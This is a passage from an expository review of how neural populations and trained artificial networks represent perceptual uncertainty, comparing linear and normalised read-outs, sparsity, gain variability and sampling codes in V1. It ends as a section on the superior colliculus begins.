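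Kalburge and Lengyel trained networks with linear outputs on cue combination, coordinate transformation and Kalman filtering. They then fitted one probe to recover the posterior from the hidden activity and another to reconstruct the original inputs. If a hidden layer had computed the posterior and discarded everything else, the first probe should succeed and the second should fail. In cue combination and coordinate transformation, both succeeded, and the second generally reconstructed the inputs about as well as it did from a plain copy of them. In the recurrent networks that performed Kalman filtering, the posterior was harder to recover from the hidden activity than from a simple store of the last few observations.

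The range of gains used in training also mattered. When Kalburge and Lengyel trained cue combination networks only on the two lowest gains and tested them on higher ones, the probes recovered the posterior well early in training but less well later. By the end, they could recover little more from the hidden layer than an estimate with a fixed margin of error. A linear output therefore does not guarantee that the hidden layer retains information about uncertainty.

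These results are compatible with a real difference between the hidden layer and its inputs. No weighted sum of the input activities can depend on position but not on gain, so a network with a linear output must change the format of its inputs even if it keeps all the information in them. Kalburge and Lengyel agree that the trained networks reformat their inputs, but they reserve the term "probabilistic representation" for codes that also discard what is irrelevant to the posterior, or at least separate the posterior from it in a form that a linear read-out can recover. They found no consistent sign of this weaker property either. In coordinate transformation, a linear probe recovered the posterior better from the trained layer than from a copy of the inputs, but it fell short of a nonlinear probe by about as much as it did in untrained networks.

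### Sparsity in some tasks, mean activity in others

Orhan and Ma then asked which feature of the hidden activity changed with the strength of the input. Across trials, they correlated the mean activity of the input neurons with the mean and the kurtosis (a measure of sparsity) of the hidden activity. In a network trained on coordinate transformation, hidden activity was sparser when the input was stronger (r = 0.81), but its mean did not correlate significantly with input strength (r = 0.09). Networks trained on cue combination, Kalman filtering and binary categorisation showed the same pattern.

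In causal inference, visual search and stimulus demixing, by contrast, mean hidden activity rose with the input and sparsity changed little. Orhan and Ma found similar results in recurrent networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units, which are somewhat closer to real neural circuits.

They attribute the difference to how the correct output depends on the gain. A task is gain-invariant if multiplying all the inputs by a common factor leaves the correct output unchanged. Estimating a position is gain-invariant because the factor cancels when the weighted sum is divided by the total. In a gain-dependent task, the weighted sum that feeds the output unit has to change with the gain.

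The five neurons from the previous section can illustrate both kinds. Their responses of (0, 1, 3, 4, 2) give a position estimate of 0.7. Suppose that the task is instead to judge whether the spot is at 0 or at 1, and that both are equally likely beforehand. With σ = 1, the logarithm of the odds in favour of 1 is

Σ rᵢ(φᵢ − ½) = 7 − 5 = 2,

which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Doubling every response leaves the position estimate at 0.7 but doubles the log odds to 4, which raises the probability to 0.98. Causal inference works in much the same way. The optimal input to its sigmoid grows roughly in proportion to the gain, because stronger evidence should make the judgement more confident.

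Categorisation tasks are not always gain-dependent. In binary categorisation the two classes overlap, so even an observer who knew the orientation exactly could not be certain of the class. As the gain rises, the log odds in the formula for the optimal decision level off at the value they would have if the orientation were known exactly. This may be why binary categorisation fell into the same group as the position tasks. Orhan and Ma stress that gain-dependence is a matter of degree, and that changing the parameters can alter it within a single task.

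The reported correlations use input strength as a stand-in for certainty. The two are proportional in cue combination, at least away from the ends of the stimulus range. They are less closely related in coordinate transformation, because one weak input is enough to make the answer uncertain. By the formula in the previous section, two inputs of 10 spikes each give the same precision as a single population with 5 spikes. Inputs of 18 and 2 spikes have the same mean, but give only the precision of a single population with 1.8 spikes. The correlation of 0.81 is therefore direct evidence that sparsity tracks input strength, but only indirect evidence that it tracks posterior uncertainty.

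### How biases and thresholds produce the two patterns

To explain the patterns, Orhan and Ma used a mean-field model, which replaces the individual hidden units with a statistical description of a typical one. For a given input pattern at gain 1, the weighted sums that reach different hidden units have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The units' biases have mean μ_b and standard deviation σ_b. If both vary like Gaussian variables, the total input to a unit at gain g has mean m and standard deviation d:

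m = gμ + μ_b  and  d = √(g²σ² + σ_b²).

Let P(x) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than x, and p(x) its density at x. The fraction of hidden units with a positive total input, and hence a nonzero response, is P(m/d). The mean activity of the whole layer, including the silent units, is

m · P(m/d) + d · p(m/d).

If the output weights are statistically independent of the hidden responses, a linear output is proportional to their mean. For the output not to depend on the gain g, this mean must stay the same as g changes. Orhan and Ma searched for the parameters that kept the mean as constant as possible, and fixed its average level to rule out the trivial solution of a silent hidden layer. The best parameters combined a negative μ, a positive μ_b and a large σ_b. Input activities are never negative, so a negative μ means that the weights from the input are inhibitory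 on average.

The table shows two cases, both with σ = 1. The parameter values are illustrative and do not come from trained networks. Case A (μ = −0.65, μ_b = 1.3, σ_b = 1) resembles the networks for gain-invariant tasks. Case B (μ = μ_b = −0.1, σ_b = 0.5) resembles the causal inference networks.

| Case | Gain | Active units | Mean of the active units | Mean of all units | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
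| A | 1 | 68% | 1.40 | 0.95 | 3.6 |
| A | 2 | 50% | 1.78 | 0.89 | 5.4 |
| A | 3 | 42% | 2.30 | 0.96 | 6.9 |
| B | 1 | 43% | 0.82 | 0.35 | 6.7 |
| B | 2 | 44% | 1.54 | 0.68 | 6.4 |
| B | 3 | 45% | 2.29 | 1.02 | 6.3 |

In case A, the positive biases keep most units active when the input is weak. A higher gain strengthens the average inhibition, which silences some of them. It also spreads the total inputs more widely, so the units that remain active respond more strongly. Together, these effects leave the mean nearly unchanged but concentrate the activity in fewer units, and the kurtosis almost doubles. In case B, the average input and bias are close to zero, so the gain has little effect on which units are active. It mostly multiplies their responses, so the mean nearly triples while the kurtosis hardly changes.

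The trained networks had the expected parameters. In networks trained on coordinate transformation, the input weights were skewed towards negative values and the average bias was positive, whereas in networks trained on causal inference, the average input weight and average bias were both close to zero.

The model makes a strong assumption about the output weights. To estimate a position, a network needs output weights that are related to what its hidden units respond to. With such weights, a linear output can stay constant while the mean hidden activity changes, so a linear read-out does not require a steady mean. The model shows why training might tend towards a steady mean, and the correlations show that it did in these networks.

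The type of hidden unit also matters, since Orhan and Ma's mechanism relies on a threshold below which units fall silent. van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, found that in very wide networks with linear outputs, the learned code depended on the hidden units' nonlinearity. Linear units each responded to every class, at different strengths. Large groups of sigmoidal units shared the same class preferences, and only a few rectified linear units responded to any class. The overlaps between the activity patterns for different inputs were still similar across the three types of unit.

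Even the scale of a linear read-out can affect what a network learns. In van Meegen and Sompolinsky's theory, the hidden layer of a wide network learns strong features of the task if the sum over its N hidden units is divided by N at the output, but its features stay mostly random if the sum is divided by √N. Their "sparse" codes concern which units distinguish the classes, rather than how activity changes with uncertainty from trial to trial, so they do not test Orhan and Ma's result. They do suggest that the result might not hold for other types of hidden unit or other output scales.

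### The same tasks with a normalised output

In a supplement to their preprint, Orhan and Ma report what happened when they changed the read-out. They trained networks on the three tasks with numerical outputs, but used

ŝ = Σ wᵢhᵢ / Σ hᵢ

as the output, where hᵢ is the activity of hidden unit i. In these networks, mean hidden activity carried the precision of the posterior, and sparsity did not. The input weights were also different. They were distributed roughly symmetrically around zero, without the skew towards inhibition.

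With a normalised read-out, the skew is no longer necessary because the division cancels a common factor, as it did for the five neurons. Rectified linear units with zero bias triple their responses when their input triples, so the hidden layer can scale with its input and the division then removes the gain. With a linear read-out, the hidden layer has to remove the effect of the gain itself, which it did in Orhan and Ma's networks through biases and inhibition.

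Orhan and Ma retrained the networks for this comparison, whereas the earlier comparison between the Poisson and mixture decoders reinterpreted the same responses. The mean and kurtosis of the hidden activity can be measured without a decoder, so a change in what they correlate with must come from a change in the activity itself. The choice of read-out therefore changed the representation as well as its description. The sparsity is a by-product of training the linear output to ignore the gain, and that output still does not read it.

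Orhan and Ma did not report this comparison for the tasks with categories. In a gain-dependent task, a normalised output cannot respond to a change that only scales the hidden activity. To affect the output, the gain would have to change the shape of the hidden pattern, perhaps including its sparsity. The relation between tasks and codes might therefore reverse under a normalised read-out, but this remains a conjecture.

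In *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026), Safaai, Richards and colleagues trained networks of model neurons with branching dendrites to classify images. Inhibition acted by division within each branch in some networks and by subtraction in others. When they replaced a nonlinear output with a linear one and trained the networks again, accuracy generally fell, more so in the subtractive networks. They caution that the neurons and the output learn together, so a new output can change what the neurons compute. To compare fixed representations, they fitted probes to the neurons' frozen responses. In networks with mostly excitatory connections, the advantage of division was larger when measured with these probes than with the networks' own outputs.

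Safaai and colleagues also show that division somewhere in a network is not enough to remove the gain. After training on clean images, random changes in brightness harmed the divisive networks more than the subtractive ones. One likely reason is that the denominator includes a constant, as in the formula for cortical normalisation, and this constant matters most when the inputs are weak. An end branch computes E/(1 + E + I), where E is excitation and I is inhibition. If E and I are both 2, tripling them raises the result only from 0.40 to 0.46, but if both are 0.2, tripling them raises it from 0.14 to 0.27. The normalised output in Orhan and Ma's networks has no such constant.

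Networks that learn from images without labels offer a partial parallel. Many are trained to produce similar output vectors for two altered versions of the same image. Similarity is usually measured by cosine similarity, which divides out the vectors' lengths. Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, found that these lengths nevertheless reflect the network's confidence. Compared with the vectors for the training images, those for new images of the same kind were slightly shorter, and those for images from a different set were much shorter.

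Cosine similarity depends only on a vector's direction, so its gradient is perpendicular to the vector, and each step along the gradient makes the vector longer. For example, a step of 0.5 from a vector of length 2 gives a length of √4.25, or about 2.06. Draganov and colleagues explain that images that resemble many training examples receive more of these updates and end up with longer vectors. Length therefore reflects how familiar an image is, whereas mean activity in Orhan and Ma's networks reflects how strong the current input is. In both cases, confidence appears in a quantity that the division removes.

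### The referee's objection

A referee raised the difficulty that the second set of networks creates, asking in Nature Communications' *Peer Review File* whether the dependence on the decoder means that "little meaning can be attached to this analysis", given that nobody knows what the appropriate decoder is. Orhan and Ma replied that the sparsity result is conditional on a linear read-out, but that this assumption is common in the literature and therefore not wholly unrealistic. They cited six papers that make it. The published article includes the caveat, the references and a similar defence.

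The reply answers the referee's objection for the artificial networks, because their read-out is known exactly and changing it changed the result, which makes the conditional claim informative. The reply is not sufficient for the brain. The popularity of an assumption among researchers is weak evidence about what neurons do with their inputs, especially as researchers often choose linear decoders for their simplicity. The objection therefore still applies to any inference from these networks to the code in a particular brain area, unless there is independent evidence about that area's read-out.

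The same referee objected that the article presented gain invariance "as if it were a law of nature", although it follows from how Orhan and Ma set up their inputs. They accepted this and restricted the discussion to inputs whose reliability depends on a purely multiplicative gain. The account of sparsity and mean activity therefore does not cover the motion-selective inputs described earlier, where contrast or coherence does more than scale the responses.

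The referee also asked how a code could depend on the task if an animal has learned two tasks and either switches between them or does both at once. Orhan and Ma suggested that a separate group of neurons could signal the current task and switch the population from one code to the other. That could work for switching, but it is less clear how it would help an animal that does both tasks at once. A population that feeds several read-outs at once might have to work for all of them, and it might then show neither of the two simple patterns.

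### Predictions for recordings

Orhan and Ma made predictions for brain areas close to the behavioural read-out. In a gain-invariant task, raising the contrast of a stimulus should make the population's activity sparser, and animals should perform better when activity is sparser. In a gain-dependent task, mean activity should track certainty instead. Across areas and tasks, the more strongly sparsity tracks uncertainty, the more weakly mean activity should track it.

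Orhan and Ma also made a prediction for single neurons from their trained networks, where higher gain narrowed the hidden units' tuning curves in coordinate transformation but mostly scaled them in causal inference. They cite recordings from MT and two neighbouring areas in which tuning curves sharpened as predicted. However, they cite one of these studies elsewhere as evidence that motion coherence does more than multiply neurons' responses. If the inputs to an area already have sharper tuning when coherence is high, sharper tuning in that area is weak evidence about its read-out.

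Mean activity would also be hard to interpret. If it rises with contrast in a gain-invariant task, the next stage may divide by total activity, as in the retrained networks, or the recorded neurons may be far from the read-out and pass on the gain of their inputs. Sparser activity with a steady mean would be more distinctive, but other processes that silence weakly driven neurons could also produce it.

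It is also uncertain whether animals learn as these networks do. Orhan and Ma trained a network on the same sequence of binary categorisation trials that a monkey had seen, with matched sensory noise and a learning rate fitted to the monkey's performance. The network reproduced the monkey's learning curve and the order in which different simple decision rules best described the monkey's choices. But people learned faster than the networks, possibly because the experimenters had told them about the task. The comparison supports error-based learning as a model of the monkey's behaviour but does not show how the monkey's neurons represented uncertainty.

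The hidden units may also have been too simple to reveal some candidate codes. They add no noise of their own, so all the variability in the hidden layer comes from the inputs. *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* proposes that uncertainty in visual cortex is represented by the variability of neurons' gain, not its average level. Networks without internal noise are poorly suited to testing this proposal.

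A feature of neural activity can correlate with uncertainty on average and still estimate it poorly on a single trial. Dehaene, Coen-Cagli and Pouget (2021), in *Investigating the representation of uncertainty in neuronal circuits*, modelled how barn owls locate a sound from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears. Earlier recordings had shown that the width of neurons' tuning curves in the owl's midbrain tracks the average reliability of the sound. In the model, several features, including tuning width, correlated with uncertainty on average, but none estimated it accurately from trial to trial. Applying Bayes' rule to the activity pattern of the whole population gave accurate trial-by-trial estimates.

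This criticism applies less to Orhan and Ma's correlations, because they used single trials rather than averages. But the trials included a wide range of gains, which can produce a high correlation even if sparsity explains little of the variation in certainty at any one gain. A correlation of 0.81 also leaves about a third of the variance unexplained. An experimenter who found the predicted link between contrast and sparsity would therefore still have to show that sparsity predicts how certain the animal is on each trial when contrast is fixed.

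## The same visual cortex responses under different decoders

Orhan and Ma could train a network with a new output and see how its hidden activity changed. Neurophysiologists cannot replace a brain area's read-out in this way, but they can apply different decoders to the same recorded spikes. In V1, conclusions about what the spikes encode depend on the decoder's form, its weights, and the variable it is used to estimate.

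### Learned weights and assumed weights

A group at New York University recorded five populations of 40 to 74 neurons in the V1 of three anaesthetised macaques. On each trial the monkey's eyes faced a grating that drifted in one of 72 directions, 5 degrees apart, for 1.28 seconds. The researchers counted each neuron's spikes and tried to recover the grating's orientation θ with decoders of the form

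log L(θ) = Σ Wᵢ(θ)rᵢ + B(θ)

Here L(θ) is the likelihood of θ, the probability of the observed counts if the grating had orientation θ. Each orientation has its own weights and offset B, and the estimate is the orientation with the highest total.

One decoder used the weights that theory gives for independent Poisson neurons, which are the logarithms of the tuning curves, as in the formula for the seven neurons. The other learned its weights and offsets from the recordings by finding the linear boundary that best separated the responses to each pair of neighbouring orientations. In a population of 60 neurons, the learned decoder gave exactly the right orientation on 90% of trials, with an average error of 0.8 degrees. The Poisson decoder was exactly right on 62%, with an average error of 2.3 degrees. Both decoders are linear and used the same spikes, so knowing that a read-out is linear is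 not enough to determine how much information it can recover.

Much of the difference came from variability that the neurons shared. Their spike counts tended to rise and fall together from trial to trial, with an average correlation of 0.17 between pairs. Suppose one neuron fires 12 spikes on average to one grating and 10 to another, while a second neuron averages 10 to both. A decoder that treats the neurons as independent ignores the second one, but a decoder that accounts for their correlation can use it to remove some of the first neuron's noise. If each count has a variance of 10 and their covariance is 5, subtracting half of the second count from the first preserves the average difference of 2 spikes between gratings and lowers the noise variance from 10 to 7.5.

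To measure the effect, the researchers shuffled each neuron's responses to a given grating across trials. This preserves each neuron's variability but removes the trial-to-trial correlations between neurons. A decoder trained on the shuffled responses got only 64% of the original trials right, hardly more than the Poisson decoder. Averaged over the five populations, it did slightly worse than the Poisson decoder.

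The shared variability explained less of the gap in a different task. With random groups of 20 neurons, the learned decoder told two orientations apart with 75% accuracy when they differed by 2.6 degrees. The decoder trained on shuffled responses needed a difference of 3.7 degrees, and the Poisson decoder needed 6.0. Most of the gap between the learned and Poisson decoders must therefore have another cause, possibly that strong responses vary less than a Poisson distribution predicts.

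Which neurons matter also depends on how far apart the orientations being judged are. For orientations 90 degrees apart, the decoders gave the largest weights to neurons that preferred one of the two. For orientations 5 degrees apart, the largest weights went to neurons that preferred orientations further away, because their tuning curves are steep at the two being judged. Neurons that prefer one of the two are of little use here because they respond almost equally to both.

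When the researchers changed the contrast, the weights could stay nearly the same as long as the offset changed. The Poisson formula may explain this. As with the seven neurons, the gain drops out when the weighted sums for different orientations are compared, but the offset −Σ fᵢ(θ) grows in proportion to the gain. The offset matters here because a few dozen real neurons cover some orientations better than others. The researchers suggested that a circuit could set the offset from the total local activity. Total activity would then enter the read-out through the offset instead of through a division.

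The learned decoder had advantages that V2 may lack: it was trained with the true orientation for every trial and could use spikes counted over more than a second. Its success shows that a linear read-out of V1 would benefit from learning the shared variability. Recordings from anaesthetised animals cannot show whether any brain area has learned it.

### A threshold that discards information

In this comparison, the better decoder recovered more information. But some changes to the responses, such as those caused by the firing threshold, help one decoder and hurt another. A neuron's membrane potential varies continuously, but the neuron fires only when the potential exceeds a threshold, so differences below the threshold disappear from its output.

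Simple cells are V1 neurons that respond to bars or gratings of a particular orientation at a particular position. Two such cells might both prefer vertical gratings, but one responds to a light bar where the other responds to a dark one. As a vertical grating moves, their membrane potentials, measured from their average, alternate between (12, −12) and (−12, 12) millivolts. A horizontal grating leaves them at (0, 0). This is the midpoint of the two vertical patterns, so no linear read-out can separate it from both, as with the dense and sparse patterns earlier.

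If each cell now fires in proportion to how far its potential exceeds 3 millivolts, the vertical patterns become (9, 0) and (0, 9) and the horizontal one stays at (0, 0), so a plain sum separates vertical from horizontal.

In *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells*, Gáspár, Polack and colleagues (2019) simulated this effect in a population of 500 simple cells with noisy membrane potentials. A linear decoder had to assign each grating to one of ten orientation ranges, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. Using the membrane potentials, the decoder was right about 87% of the time when every grating had the same phase (the position of its bars), but it did no better than guessing when the phase varied.

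They then raised the firing threshold step by step and compared the linear decoder with a Bayesian one. The Bayesian decoder used full knowledge of how the model produced its responses and summed the probability of each orientation over all possible phases, so no other decoder could do better. Its accuracy only fell as the threshold rose, because a threshold cannot add information. The linear decoder's accuracy rose to a peak at a threshold of about −57 millivolts, about 3 millivolts above the average potential, and then fell as more cells went silent.

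A higher threshold removes information but makes the responses sparser, and sparser responses are easier to separate linearly. Gáspár and colleagues found that they could predict the linear decoder's score from the Bayesian decoder's score and the sparsity of the responses alone. They took the amount by which the Bayesian decoder exceeded guessing, multiplied it by the sparsity and added back the 10% for guessing. Across thresholds, the prediction correlated with the actual score at 0.98. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, the threshold lowers the total information about orientation while raising the information usable by linear predictors. In the simulated V1, the threshold sets the sparsity, which makes orientation easier to read, whereas in Orhan and Ma's networks sparsity varied with the strength of the input.

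No threshold made orientation linearly decodable under varying phase in model populations that resembled the retina or the lateral geniculate nucleus (the relay between retina and cortex), where cells have no preferred orientation. Of the grating features that the decoder had to ignore, contrast impaired decoding the least because it only scales the responses. Variation in phase and bar spacing impaired decoding far more.

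V1 thresholds should lie near the value at which a linear decoder performs best if V1 serves such a decoder, but they can lie anywhere low enough to lose little information if V1's purpose is to pass on as much as possible. Gáspár and colleagues measured four simple cells in awake mice and found thresholds between 1.8 and 3.8 millivolts above each cell's average potential. All four were in the range where a linear decoder reaches at least 90% of its best score, and randomly exchanging the cells' properties rarely produced a match this good (p = 0.01). Three of the four were also in the range that preserves at least 90% of the total information, but that range is so broad that the match means little (p = 0.54).

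Four cells are weak evidence for a claim about what V1 is for, and a threshold just above the average potential might have other benefits, such as reducing the number of spikes. The better argument for the linear decoder is anatomical. V1 also contains complex cells, which respond to a preferred orientation whatever the phase. In the standard model, a complex cell adds up the rectified or squared responses of simple cells with different phases. The linear decoder does nearly the same computation on the simulated firing rates, so at least one plausible receiver of simple-cell activity resembles it.

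### Three accounts of where V1 holds uncertainty

Researchers agree that the orientation of a stimulus is reflected in which neurons respond most, but they disagree about which feature of the activity reflects uncertainty about that orientation. According to probabilistic population codes, it is the overall gain of the responses. Others propose that it is the variability of the gain, or how responses fluctuate as the brain draws samples from a probability distribution. Each proposal implies a different decoder, and the same spikes can indicate high uncertainty under one decoder and low uncertainty under another.

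Suppose four neurons with the same tuning respond to a stimulus during three successive intervals. On trial A, they fire (2, 4, 6, 8) spikes in every interval. On trial B, they fire (8, 8, 8, 8), then (2, 2, 2, 2), then (5, 5, 5, 5). Both trials total 60 spikes, but the counts vary only across neurons on trial A and only across intervals on trial B.

| Account | Sign of high uncertainty | What the decoder computes | Trial A | Trial B |
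|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response gain | Low total activity | Weighted sums of the spike counts | Same as B | Same as A |
| Variability of gain | Large differences between similarly tuned neurons | Squares, sums and a division across neurons | Uncertain | Certain |
| Samples over time | Large changes from moment to moment | Spread of successive responses | Certain | Uncertain |

Real trials are less extreme, and some versions of the sampling account spread the samples across neurons instead of time. But the example shows why researchers can agree about the spikes and still disagree about the code. The decoder for response gain needs the least computation. The other two need at least a square or a comparison, which a single weighted sum cannot compute.

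### Variability of gain, and how quickly it can be read

Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020), in *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, start from the fact that spike counts in visual cortex often vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. In their model, a neuron's firing rate is the product of its average response to the stimulus and a gain that fluctuates around 1. If λ is the average spike count and σ_G the standard deviation of the gain, then

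variance of the count = λ + σ_G²λ².

The first term is ordinary Poisson noise, and the second comes from the fluctuating gain. They propose that the average response indicates the orientation and that σ_G indicates how uncertain it is.

Hénaff and colleagues tested this on recordings from single neurons in V1 and V2 of anaesthetised macaques. The stimuli were mixtures of gratings, made more ambiguous by lowering the contrast or widening the spread of orientations. For each neuron and kind of stimulus, they estimated how precisely an optimal decoder could recover orientation from that neuron's responses. In one V1 neuron, lowering the contrast from 100% to 33% roughly halved the average response and raised gain variability (σ_G) from 0.10 to 0.25. Gain variability also rose when the spread increased. Across neurons, the median correlation between gain variability and orientation uncertainty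 was 0.49.

The Fano factor showed no consistent relation to uncertainty in the same data. It equals 1 + σ_G²λ by the formula above, so a weaker response can offset a more variable gain. A neuron with λ = 40 and σ_G = 0.1 has a Fano factor of 1.4, and so does one with λ = 10 and σ_G = 0.2. A researcher who looked only at Fano factors would conclude that response variability carries no information about uncertainty.

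Hénaff and colleagues explain the effect by noise in divisive normalisation. If the quantity that divides a neuron's response fluctuates by about 1 unit, the response fluctuates by about 10% when the divisor averages 10 and by about 25% when it averages 4. High contrast increases the divisor and makes the gain less variable, while a wide spread of orientations decreases the divisor and makes the gain more variable. With the size of the noise fitted to the high-contrast stimuli, the model correctly predicted the rise in gain variability at low contrast. On this account, the division that reduces the effect of contrast on the average response also makes the variability depend on contrast.

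Many V2 neurons respond to visual texture, which V1 neurons do not distinguish. The gain of these V2 neurons varied more for images of unstructured noise than for images with a clear texture, while V1 neurons showed no such difference. This suggests that gain variability reflects uncertainty about whatever feature an area responds to, and not just low contrast.

A later stage still has to read the variability in the time an animal usually has, which is a fraction of a second. If a neuron's gain changed quickly, that neuron would supply many values of the gain in that time. Fast fluctuations would also average out when experimenters count spikes over longer intervals. Hénaff and colleagues compared intervals from 62.5 milliseconds to 1 second and found that a slowly changing gain fitted the counts better in 85.5% of cases. Each neuron therefore supplies roughly one value of the gain per trial,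 which is not enough to estimate a variance, so the later stage has to compare many neurons.

One proposed method estimates gain variability, σ_G, from the spike counts of neurons in the same column of visual cortex. These neurons have similar tuning, so any differences between their counts beyond Poisson noise must come from their gains. If five such neurons fire 10, 14, 20, 26 and 30 spikes, the mean is 20 and the variance 68. Subtracting the Poisson variance of 20 and dividing by the square of the mean gives σ_G² = 48/400 = 0.12, or σ_G of about 0.35. This requires only sums, squares and a division, and the decoder needs no information about the neurons' tuning beyond which ones belong together. In a simulated population of five groups of 50 neurons, the estimate closely followed the true value.

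They also simulated a more elaborate decoder, which found the orientation, contrast and spread that made the responses of 250 neurons most likely. When its estimate of gain variability was high, its errors in orientation tended to be large. This association remained substantial with less than 100 milliseconds of activity and with two thirds of the gain fluctuations shared between neurons. Shared fluctuations make gain variability harder to estimate because they do not make neurons differ from one another. But this decoder derived gain variability from its estimates of contrast and spread, and average responses also carry information about both. Its success is therefore weaker evidence for a code based on variability than the success of the column method, which measures variability directly.

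Hénaff and colleagues had recorded single neurons, so they could only simulate the population read-out. Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and colleagues (2024), in *How does V1 population activity inform perceptual certainty?*, recorded V1 populations in awake macaques viewing oriented stimuli of varying quality. They decoded the orientation and its uncertainty from the population, then compared how well simple features of the activity tracked the decoded uncertainty. The overall size of the response, its dispersion and the variability of gain all tracked it, and the variability of gain tracked it most strongly.

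This answers part of the criticism by Dehaene and colleagues, who had shown in their model of the owl that features that track uncertainty on average can fail to do so on single trials. The comparison does not identify the brain's code, because its standard is the output of a decoder, and a decoder with different noise assumptions could assign different uncertainties to the same trials and change the ranking. All three features were informative, so later areas could use any of them or a combination.

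### Samples that also form a population code

The sampling account ties response variability more directly to uncertainty. According to *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, the membrane potentials of V1 neurons at successive moments are samples from a posterior distribution over the features of the image. When the image leaves the features uncertain, the samples vary widely. The account explains why raising the contrast or enlarging the stimulus reduces variability in V1, while changing the orientation has little effect. It also explains why spontaneous activity resembles activity during stimulation.

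A decoder of a sampling-based code has to collect samples, which takes time. Hénaff and colleagues regard slow gain fluctuations as evidence against sampling over time, because a neuron whose gain hardly changes during a trial supplies few independent samples. However, their result concerns only one component of the variability and does not affect versions of the code that spread samples across neurons.

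Researchers have often treated sampling and probabilistic population codes as rivals. *A probabilistic population code based on neural samples* (Shivkumar, Lange and colleagues, 2018) showed mathematically that the same activity can be both kinds of code. In the paper's model, V1 explains an image as a sum of learned components, such as small oriented edges. Each neuron stands for one component, and its activity at any moment is a sample of how strongly that component is present. If x is the vector of activities and the columns of the matrix A are the components, then Ax is the image that the activity describes.

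An experimenter who shows gratings usually wants to know about something else, namely the orientation s. Let T(s) be the image of a grating with orientation s, and suppose that noise with variance σ² in every pixel separates the grating from what the brain receives. With many samples, what the activity implies about s depends only on their average x̄:

p(s|x̄) ∝ p(s) exp(−|T(s) − Ax̄|² / 2σ²).

An orientation is probable if its grating resembles the image that the average activity describes. Expanding the square gives one term without s, which drops out, one term without x̄, and a product of the two:

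p(s|x̄) ∝ g(s) exp(h(s)·x̄),  with h(s) = AᵀT(s)/σ².

The log posterior is thus a weighted sum of average firing rates plus an offset. Probabilistic population codes have this form, and so do the decoders that the New York group applied to its recordings.

A miniature version has two pixels and two neurons, one for each pixel. A vertical grating lights up only the first pixel, (1, 0), and a horizontal grating only the second, (0, 1). If the neurons' average activities are 0.8 and 0.3 and σ² = 0.25, the log odds in favour of vertical are (0.8 − 0.3)/0.25 = 2, which gives a probability of 0.88 if both gratings were equally likely beforehand. The result is the same whether the samples lay close to 0.8 and 0.3 or fluctuated widely around them.

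The same spikes therefore carry two kinds of uncertainty. The brain's uncertainty about the components of the image appears in the variability of the responses, while the uncertainty about orientation depends only on their average. Adding noise to a grating makes its orientation more uncertain but, in this model, does not necessarily make the neurons more variable. Whether V1 carries uncertainty in its mean activity or in its variability thus depends on which variable the uncertainty is about.

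The model also reconciles two other competing views, that firing rates encode probabilities and that they encode log probabilities. If each component is either present or absent, a neuron's firing rate is proportional to the probability that its component is present, and the same rates are linearly related to the logarithm of the probability of each orientation.

The weights h(s) depend on T(s), so they change when the experimenter replaces gratings with photographs of houses, or asks about the spacing of the bars instead of their orientation. A later area that reads V1 in this way would have to learn new weights for each task. The weights also change with contrast, unlike those of the Poisson population, because the model assumes noise of a fixed size. Shivkumar and colleagues do not offer the model as a good description of V1, and with few samples the decoded posterior is broad and erratic.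 But the model does show that sampling and population codes do not exclude each other, so recordings that fit one description may also fit the other.

### Choices as evidence about the brain's own read-out

These comparisons show what a decoder could extract from V1, but finding out what the brain extracts requires relating the activity to behaviour. Walker and colleagues make this a separate criterion for a neural representation, called functionality, and consider the test most convincing when the stimulus stays the same. If changes in decoded uncertainty still predict behaviour then, they cannot merely reflect a visible feature such as contrast.

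Their review cites several studies in which uncertainty decoded by Bayes' rule passes such tests. In people, the uncertainty decoded from brain scans of V1 correlated with the variability of their orientation reports and with their reported confidence. In monkeys, the uncertainty decoded from V1 spikes helped explain their decisions in a categorisation task. Researchers have seldom tested sampling codes against behaviour in this way, so the present evidence favours population codes partly because they have been tested more.

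Successfully predicting behaviour from decoded uncertainty does not show which read-out the brain uses. If mean activity, dispersion and gain variability all track the decoded uncertainty, as Boundy-Singer and colleagues found, behaviour that depends on one of them will correlate with the others too. A very flexible decoder can make the read-out even harder to identify, because it may combine features that no single brain area combines.

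Yang and Pitkow's test of nonlinear decoding addresses this problem by asking whether the animal's choices follow particular patterns in the activity. It considers not only single spike counts but also their squares and the products of pairs. Call any such quantity Rₖ, and suppose that the brain's estimate ŝ is a weighted sum of many of them. Let dₖ measure how sensitive Rₖ is to the stimulus, as the change in its average per unit change in s divided by its standard deviation at fixed s. Let d be the same measure for the whole estimate. If the weights are the best possible ones, the correlation between Rₖ and the estimate across repetitions of one stimulus is

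corr(Rₖ, ŝ) = dₖ / d.

The best weights account for the noise that the quantities share in a way that makes each quantity's covariance with the estimate proportional to how much that quantity changes with the stimulus. A product of two spike counts that is a third as sensitive as the animal should therefore have a correlation of about 0.33 with the animal's estimate. When the animal chooses between two alternatives, all the correlations shrink by roughly the same factor.

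To tell apart the dense and sparse patterns described earlier, an animal must use squares or products, so in this test its choices should correlate with those rather than with the counts. If the products carried information but were unrelated to the choices, the brain would not be using that information. Yang and Pitkow applied the test to V1 recordings from monkeys that judged which of two distributions an oriented stimulus came from, and found that the choices were consistent with nearly optimal nonlinear decoding.

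This is better evidence against a purely linear read-out than any comparison of decoding accuracy, because it uses the animal's own decisions. However, it provides little information about the mechanism. The nonlinear step may take place over several stages between V1 and the decision, each of which could still apply a weighted sum followed by a threshold. When many neurons carry overlapping information, quite different weights also give almost the same estimates, so they cannot be distinguished from the animal's choices. A correlation does not establish the direction of influence either, since V1 receives feedback from later areas and its activity may reflect a decision that has already begun to form. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter has to change the activity directly and observe how the behaviour changes.

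## Eye movements as a test of summing against averaging

The superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, is well suited to such an experiment because its activity moves the eyes. Its deeper layers contain a map of saccades, the rapid jumps of the eyes from one point to another. The map runs from small saccades at the front to large ones at the back, and from upward saccades near the midline to downward ones further out. Each cell fires most for one saccade, its preferred vector, and less for similar ones, so any single saccade involves a mound of activity 2 to 3 millimetres across.

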